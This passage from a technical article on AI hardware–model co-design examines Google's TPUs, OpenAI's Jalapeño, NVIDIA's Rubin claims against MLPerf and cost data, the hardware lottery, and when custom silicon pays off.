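The chips differ in the direction that Ma and Patterson recommend, but only moderately. TPU 8i can perform 1,174 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while decode for one user with 4-bit weights needs only four per byte. The extra arithmetic capacity lets the chip also handle prefill and large batches, and Vahdat stresses that both chips can run various workloads. Google reports that TPU 8i delivers up to 80% more inference performance per dollar than Ironwood, but it also has more memory and faster links, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of specialization.

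Google added two more chips to the range within seven months, which Vahdat announced in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (November 2026). According to Telecompaper's *Google debuts specialised tensor accelerators for AI inference*, the 8i Max puts two existing TPU 8i chips in one package for AI agents with very long contexts. Repackaging a finished chip is one way to respond to new models without redesigning the silicon.

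OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for language-model inference, in June 2026. The chip went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, and OpenAI's own models sped up the work. That is fast, but deployment takes longer. *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, says that chips were running in the laboratory in June and that deployment would start by the end of 2026. The design must therefore have begun by September 2025, about 15 months before the end of 2026. DeepSeek released V3.2, V4 and V4.1-Flash within a similar period.

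OpenAI says early tests of Jalapeño point to performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art". Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports gains in efficiency and throughput over Blackwell. But by the time Jalapeño reaches data centres in large numbers, it will have to compete with Rubin.

Amazon also designs its own accelerators. Trainium3, its first AI chip made with a 3-nanometre process, began shipping in December 2025. But Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, so custom chips have not displaced them.

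NVIDIA went further towards specialization in September 2025, when it announced Rubin CPX, a processor for prefill that uses cheaper graphics memory instead of HBM. Other GPUs then handle decode. Splitting the phases saves HBM, but the operator has to guess how many chips of each kind to buy, and a change in the model can make that ratio wrong. If an operator had bought prefill chips for a model that used 16 billion active parameters in both phases, switching to V4.1-Flash, which uses only 8 billion in prefill, would leave about half of those chips idle on short prompts, unless they could do other work.

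### When models outgrow on-chip memory

Cerebras and Groq made a much bigger bet on one kind of workload. Their chips relied solely on on-chip SRAM, the fast memory that ordinary processors use for caches, until language models became too large for it. Cerebras made its chip from an entire silicon wafer. Ma and Patterson consider the bet plausible for the models of a decade ago, when the companies started.

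Google's TPU 8i has a lot of SRAM for a modern accelerator, but far too little for a large model's weights. DeepSeek-V3's weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, would fill the SRAM of about 1,750 of these chips, more than Google connects in one system. V4-Pro's experts would need more than 2,100 chips even if stored as 4-bit numbers. Google therefore keeps the weights in HBM and uses the SRAM for data such as the KV cache.

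SRAM can still be valuable as part of a larger system. In December 2025, NVIDIA agreed to license Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion. Changes in models can also make a small memory more useful after the chip is finished. The 384 MB of SRAM on one TPU 8i holds about 5,500 tokens of DeepSeek-V3's cache, but about 430,000 tokens of V4.1-Flash's.

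## Judging a co-design claim and deciding how closely to couple the layers

Google and a few other companies now plan chips around the models they expect to run. Published speedups rarely show how much this planning contributes, because a new system usually differs from the old one in its chips, interconnect, number formats and software.

### The thousandfold target

Chen and colleagues make the strongest claim for co-design. They argue that neither hardware nor algorithms can sustain progress alone, because a gain in one helps only when the other adapts to it. Their target is a thousandfold gain in "intelligence per joule", the useful capability a system delivers per unit of energy. They have high confidence in a 100-fold gain within five years and moderate confidence in the thousandfold gain within six to ten years.

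A thousandfold gain in ten years works out at

1,000^(1/10) ≈ 2.0 times a year.

The 100-fold gain requires a 2.5-fold improvement each year for five years, which leaves only a 1.6-fold improvement each year for the other five years. Chen and colleagues divide the target into three factors. The table compares each factor with past progress, using Pilz and colleagues' figure for performance per watt and Tadepalli's estimates of algorithmic progress in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

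| Source of the gain | Target over ten years | Rate needed per year | Measured rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and models | 10 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 3.2 |
| Silicon and its utilization | 20 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Systems | 5 | 1.17 | no direct measure |
| Total | 1,000 | 2.0 | |

Algorithmic progress here means the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed result. The highest estimate, 3.2 times a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), comes from the prices of open models that reach a given score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The estimates are 2.7 for language-model pre-training and 2.5 for image recognition. Tadepalli combines all the estimates into a rate of about 2.5.

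At that rate, algorithms would deliver their tenfold share in two and a half years. Algorithms and chips together would reach a thousandfold gain in less than six years, with no more co-design than in the past. Reaching the target would therefore not show that closer co-design was necessary.

If the lowest estimate is right, co-design would have to supply much more of the needed improvement. That estimate comes from a study that retrained older models with and without individual innovations and found that most of the savings came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Without those changes, algorithms improved by only about 9% a year. At that rate, ten years of progress in algorithms and chips would yield roughly a 45-fold gain.

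The measured rates also reflect co-design. An estimate based on prices includes savings from kernels and number formats that fit the chips better. It may also count costs moved from inference to training as savings, since developers can use extra training compute on a small model to make it cheaper to run. A fair measure of efficiency has to count both training and inference.

### A test for joint gains

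In a March 2026 keynote (transcript in NVIDIA, 2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, credited co-design with nearly all of the performance gain that did not come from better transistors. He said that Moore's law would have made Blackwell about 1.5 times as fast as the previous generation, but that performance per watt rose 35-fold. The difference includes the effects of a narrower number format, fast links between 72 GPUs instead of eight, and new software, each of which might have helped on its own.

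A stricter test separates the changes:

1. Fix the quality of the output, for example as a minimum score on a benchmark.
2. Fix the workload, including the length of prompts and answers and the speed each user receives.
3. Give the old and new systems the same number format and the best software available for each.
4. Change one layer at a time, and retune the software after each change.
5. Change all the layers together and compare the result with the separate gains.

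If the separate changes multiply performance by *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃, and all of them together multiply it by *G*, the joint gain is

*G* / (*g*₁ × *g*₂ × *g*₃).

A result of 1 means the layers improve independently. A result above 1 means they reinforce one another, and a result below 1 means their improvements partly address the same problem.

Peak speeds give a simple example with two layers, the chip and the number format. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic units, so it has to multiply 4-bit numbers at its 8-bit speed.

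| Peak speed, TFLOP/s | 16-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 1,980 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The new chip alone gives a factor of 2.5, and the new format alone gives a factor of 2. Together they give a factor of 10.1, so the joint gain is 10.1 / (2.5 × 2), or about 2. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation of large training runs, the joint gain from lower latency and faster links is 2,500 / (5 × 20), or 25.

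A joint gain shows that the layers have to match, but not that one team has to design them. Chip makers and model developers can agree on a standard, as they did with MXFP4, and then work separately.

### NVIDIA's claims for Rubin

When NVIDIA (2026) launched Rubin in January, it said the platform would make inference tokens up to ten times cheaper than on Blackwell and train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter of the GPUs. It gave no test conditions for these figures in the announcement. NVIDIA attributed the claimed gains to "extreme codesign" across six chips: a GPU, a CPU and four chips for networking and data handling. Co-design here mostly means fitting hardware parts to one another.

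Elsewhere, NVIDIA derives the tenfold cost reduction from ten times the throughput per megawatt. This holds only if a megawatt of Rubin systems costs the same as a megawatt of Blackwell systems. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates the full cost of owning and running a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200 and $2.36 for a GB300.

CoreWeave, a cloud provider, measured ten times the throughput per megawatt on a pre-production Rubin rack as on a GB200. Both systems ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in NVFP4, so the number format doesn't explain the gain. But the GB200 used software from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's data, which they did not verify, with their own Blackwell measurements from July 2026. In that comparison, Rubin's lead over the GB300 was about twofold at up to 100 tokens per second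 per user and about fourfold at 200.

The cost advantage is smaller. At 150 tokens per second, Rubin's tokens were about eight times cheaper than those from a GB200 running the old software. At 200 tokens per second, they were five times cheaper than those from a GB200 running the old software, but only three times cheaper when the GB200 ran the new software. A year of software work had therefore made the same GB200 about 1.7 times as cost-effective at that speed.

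MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closest to an independent test. Companies submit their own results, but under common rules that include a minimum accuracy. The table divides the September 2026 results in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* by the number of GPUs, and the last column also divides by Rubin's higher hourly cost. Qwen3-VL is a model that processes images and text.

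| Test | Time limit | Rubin's throughput per GPU, relative to GB300 | Rubin's throughput per dollar, relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | none | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 80 ms per token | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 15 ms per token | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, offline | none | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, server | 12 s per query | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, interactive | 1.5 s per query | 3.7 | 2.5 |

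The Rubin results are preview submissions and will probably improve. For now, they are far from tenfold.

Better hardware could account for most of these gains. Compared with a GB300, Rubin has 2.3 times the 4-bit speed. Its launch specifications gave it 2.8 times the memory bandwidth and twice the link bandwidth, and NVIDIA's lower current figures still give 2.4 and 1.7 times. Only the interactive Qwen3-VL result is well above all of these ratios, and its tight time limit offers a likely explanation. Suppose that a decode step takes a fixed time *a* plus a time *b* for each user. Within a limit *t*, the system can then serve (*t* − *a*)/*b* users. If a new chip does everything *r* times as fast, the number of users grows by a factor of

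(*rt* − *a*) / (*t* − *a*).

With *a* = 10 ms and a chip that is twice as fast, the factor is 2.25 at a limit of 50 ms, 4 at 15 ms and 22 at 10.5 ms. The factor grows, even though the chip is the same, because the tighter limit leaves the older system almost no time for additional users.

The same effect probably explains the 5.4-fold lead per megawatt that Ibarra and colleagues found at 300 tokens per second, where the GB300 could barely run the model. It could also partly explain NVIDIA's newer claim of up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, which the company measured with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on recorded coding sessions at 160 tokens per second. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* also claims a cost advantage of up to 35 times, and notes that SemiAnalysis has yet to review the results. It is odd that the cost advantage is larger than the power advantage, because Rubin costs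 more per hour, but the two maximums may come from different speeds.

Other results separate the effects of software and hardware. According to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, software raised the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 2.77-fold in six months. In a comparison with identical software, the GB300's Blackwell Ultra GPUs were only 29% faster than ordinary Blackwell ones. An older chip with better software can outperform a newer one with standard software. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that TileRT, which compiles the whole decode step into a single kernel, ran a large model on one B200 server at up to 500 tokens per second per user, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with standard software.

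The claim that one Rubin GPU can replace four GB200s in training is still untested. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists only Blackwell systems for the June 2026 training round. Rubin's peak speed is 3.5 times the GB200's in 4-bit arithmetic and 1.6 times in 16-bit. To replace four GB200s, it would have to use a share of its peak about 1.14 times as large as the GB200 does in 4-bit training, or 2.5 times as large in 16-bit training. The claim is therefore plausible only for training in low-precision formats, or against a Blackwell run whose GPUs spent much of their time waiting for data.

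None of these sources provides all the measurements needed to calculate Rubin's joint gain. But Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, so anyone with both systems could measure what the new chip contributes before engineers adapt the software to it.

### The hardware lottery

Even a real gain from co-design has a drawback if it makes one kind of model so efficient to run that nobody tries a better one. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described this danger in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). In her account, an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

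Hooker's main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had worked out backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, and had built deep networks for images. But these networks need huge numbers of parallel multiplications, which the processors of the time did slowly. They became the dominant approach only after researchers started running them on graphics chips designed for video games. She argues that specialized AI chips now make it more expensive to explore ideas that don't fit them. She points to capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition whose operations run poorly on hardware built for large matrix multiplications.

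The history shows that unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for decades. It is much harder to tell which ideas are failing for that reason today. Capsule networks, for example, might have failed on any chip. Hooker's argument also complicates Sutton's bitter lesson. General methods may win as computation gets cheaper, but chip designers influence which methods get cheaper fastest.

Keeping the layers separate doesn't prevent the hardware lottery. If model developers take the GPU as given and chip designers optimize for the most popular models, each side reinforces the other's choice without joint planning. Chen and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem and complain of an attitude that "everything is a GPU". Huang describes the same loop as NVIDIA's main strength: the many GPUs already in use attract developers, whose new methods create new markets, which increase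 GPU sales.

Close coupling could even help a neglected idea, because a team that controls both layers can build the chip the idea needs. Choices that are hard to reverse are the greater danger. DeepSeek could drop V3's routing limit in its next model, but when models grew, nobody could add on-chip memory to the chips that relied entirely on it.

### Committing to one model or one vendor

A simple calculation shows how much a chip designer has to trust a forecast. Suppose that a specialized chip is *g* times as efficient as a general one on the planned kind of model but only *b* times as efficient if models change. With probability *p* that the plan holds, the specialized chip is better on average if

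*p* > (1 − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

A chip that doubles efficiency on the planned model and halves it on others improves expected efficiency only if the probability that it will run the planned model is above one third. If the gain is only 30%, that probability has to exceed 62%. Shorter design times raise the probability, and Chen and colleagues hope that AI tools will make chip design at least three times as fast within ten years.

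General chips also improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year in performance per dollar at the recent rate reported by Epoch AI. At that rate, a specialized chip's twofold advantage disappears in about 21 months. A specialized chip that arrives a year late has to be about 49% better than the general chips of a year earlier to match the current ones.

Hardware features can fail because developers don't adapt their models to use them. Since the Ampere generation of 2020, NVIDIA's GPUs have offered faster sparse computation, which requires two of every four weights to be zero. According to Ibarra and colleagues, nobody used it, because developers would have had to remove weights and retrain their models. Rubin applies the same pattern to activations while the model runs, which requires no retraining, but NVIDIA has published no accuracy data.

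Rubin also supports a new weight format whose value depends on model developers. Each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, and 512 weights share one table. Including the table, this takes

3 + (8 × 8)/512 = 3.125 bits per weight.

The 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would shrink from about 1,490 GB in MXFP4 to 1,090 GB, saving more than a quarter of the memory, but only if someone finds tables that preserve the model's quality. Some hardware features already have research supporting them when they arrive. For example, Rubin accepts block scales with five exponent bits, the hardware change required to run the UE5M3 paper's FP4 training method at full speed.

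A developer that relies on one vendor still has to adapt its software between chip generations. Engineers had to rewrite attention kernels for Blackwell, and Ibarra and colleagues expect similar work on many kernels for Feynman, the generation after Rubin. The developer is also exposed to that vendor's prices and shortages. Anthropic spreads its work over chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, which gives it more sources of supply but requires well-tuned software for each.

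On the other hand, a widely used general chip can stay useful for longer. Huang said in March that cloud prices for the six-year-old Ampere chips were rising because so many applications run on them. The GPU shortage probably raised prices too.

### Automated joint search

Software can search for a model and its hardware together. *A3C3* (Yildirim, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes a method that starts from small building blocks. Each block combines a few network operations with the settings that implement them in hardware, such as the number of bits and the amount of parallel work. The system measures the accuracy and speed of every block on the target chip and discards the poor ones. It then searches for the best way to combine the rest and generates the trained model and the hardware configuration.

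Another version, called EDD, replaces each either-or choice with a continuous weighting of the options, so it can use gradients to improve the network and the hardware settings together. A single objective covers accuracy, speed and the chip's limits.

The best-known result is SkyNet, a network that detects objects from drones. Nearly a third of its targets cover less than 1% of the image, so the search had to preserve fine detail within the limits of a small chip. The resulting network has 13 convolutional layers and only about 0.4 million parameters. Its developers built it for a 2019 design contest, where it won both tracks, one for a small GPU and one for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. On the GPU, the search could change only the model and its software, so only the FPGA version is fully a joint design of model and hardware.

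Some gains in this field come without joint search. Yildirim and colleagues also describe HIDA, a compiler that takes the network as fixed and optimizes only its hardware implementation. It achieved up to 8.5 times the throughput of earlier tools and cut design time from hundreds of hours to less than ten minutes.

Their examples for language models, faster decoding and a smaller KV cache, adapt the algorithm to existing GPUs. Extending the search to large models and new chips would be far harder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about four million times as many parameters as SkyNet, so a search would have to judge candidates from small, short trials. This is risky because weaker methods often looked better in short trials in Agrusa and colleagues' FP4 experiments.

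### When close coupling pays

The amount a developer spends on computing sets a lower limit on worthwhile engineering. If a project costs *E* and makes work that costs *S* run *g* times as efficiently, it pays for itself when

*S* × (1 − 1/*g*) > *E*.

To break even, a $100 million project with a 20% gain must apply to at least $600 million of spending. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so it would recover the project's cost in less than a week if the gain applied to all of that spending. A small laboratory might never spend enough to recover it.

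Plain scaling is therefore the better choice for developers who have modest computing bills or whose methods change every few months. It also suits developers who need results sooner than a redesign could deliver them, provided that chips and power are available.

Loose coupling means fitting the model to chips already on sale and relying on standard formats and portable kernels where possible. DeepSeek made most of its savings this way. Loose coupling is the safest choice when a developer uses several vendors' chips or expects its models to keep changing, because the developer can revise its decisions with the next model.

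Designing new silicon for a particular kind of model makes sense under narrower conditions. The workload must stay large and predictable for as long as it takes to design the chip and recover its cost, and the chip must remain usable if the forecast is wrong. One organization, or a few that plan together, must be able to change both the model and the hardware. Google meets these conditions better than most, and it still designed both of its 2026 TPUs to run a range of workloads. Automated search is currently most useful where trials take little time and compute and engineers can reconfigure the hardware, as with small vision models on FPGAs.

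A developer who is unsure can start by fitting the model and software to an existing chip and measuring which resource still limits performance. A custom chip is worth considering only if it would relieve that limit and the limit is likely to remain when the chip is ready.
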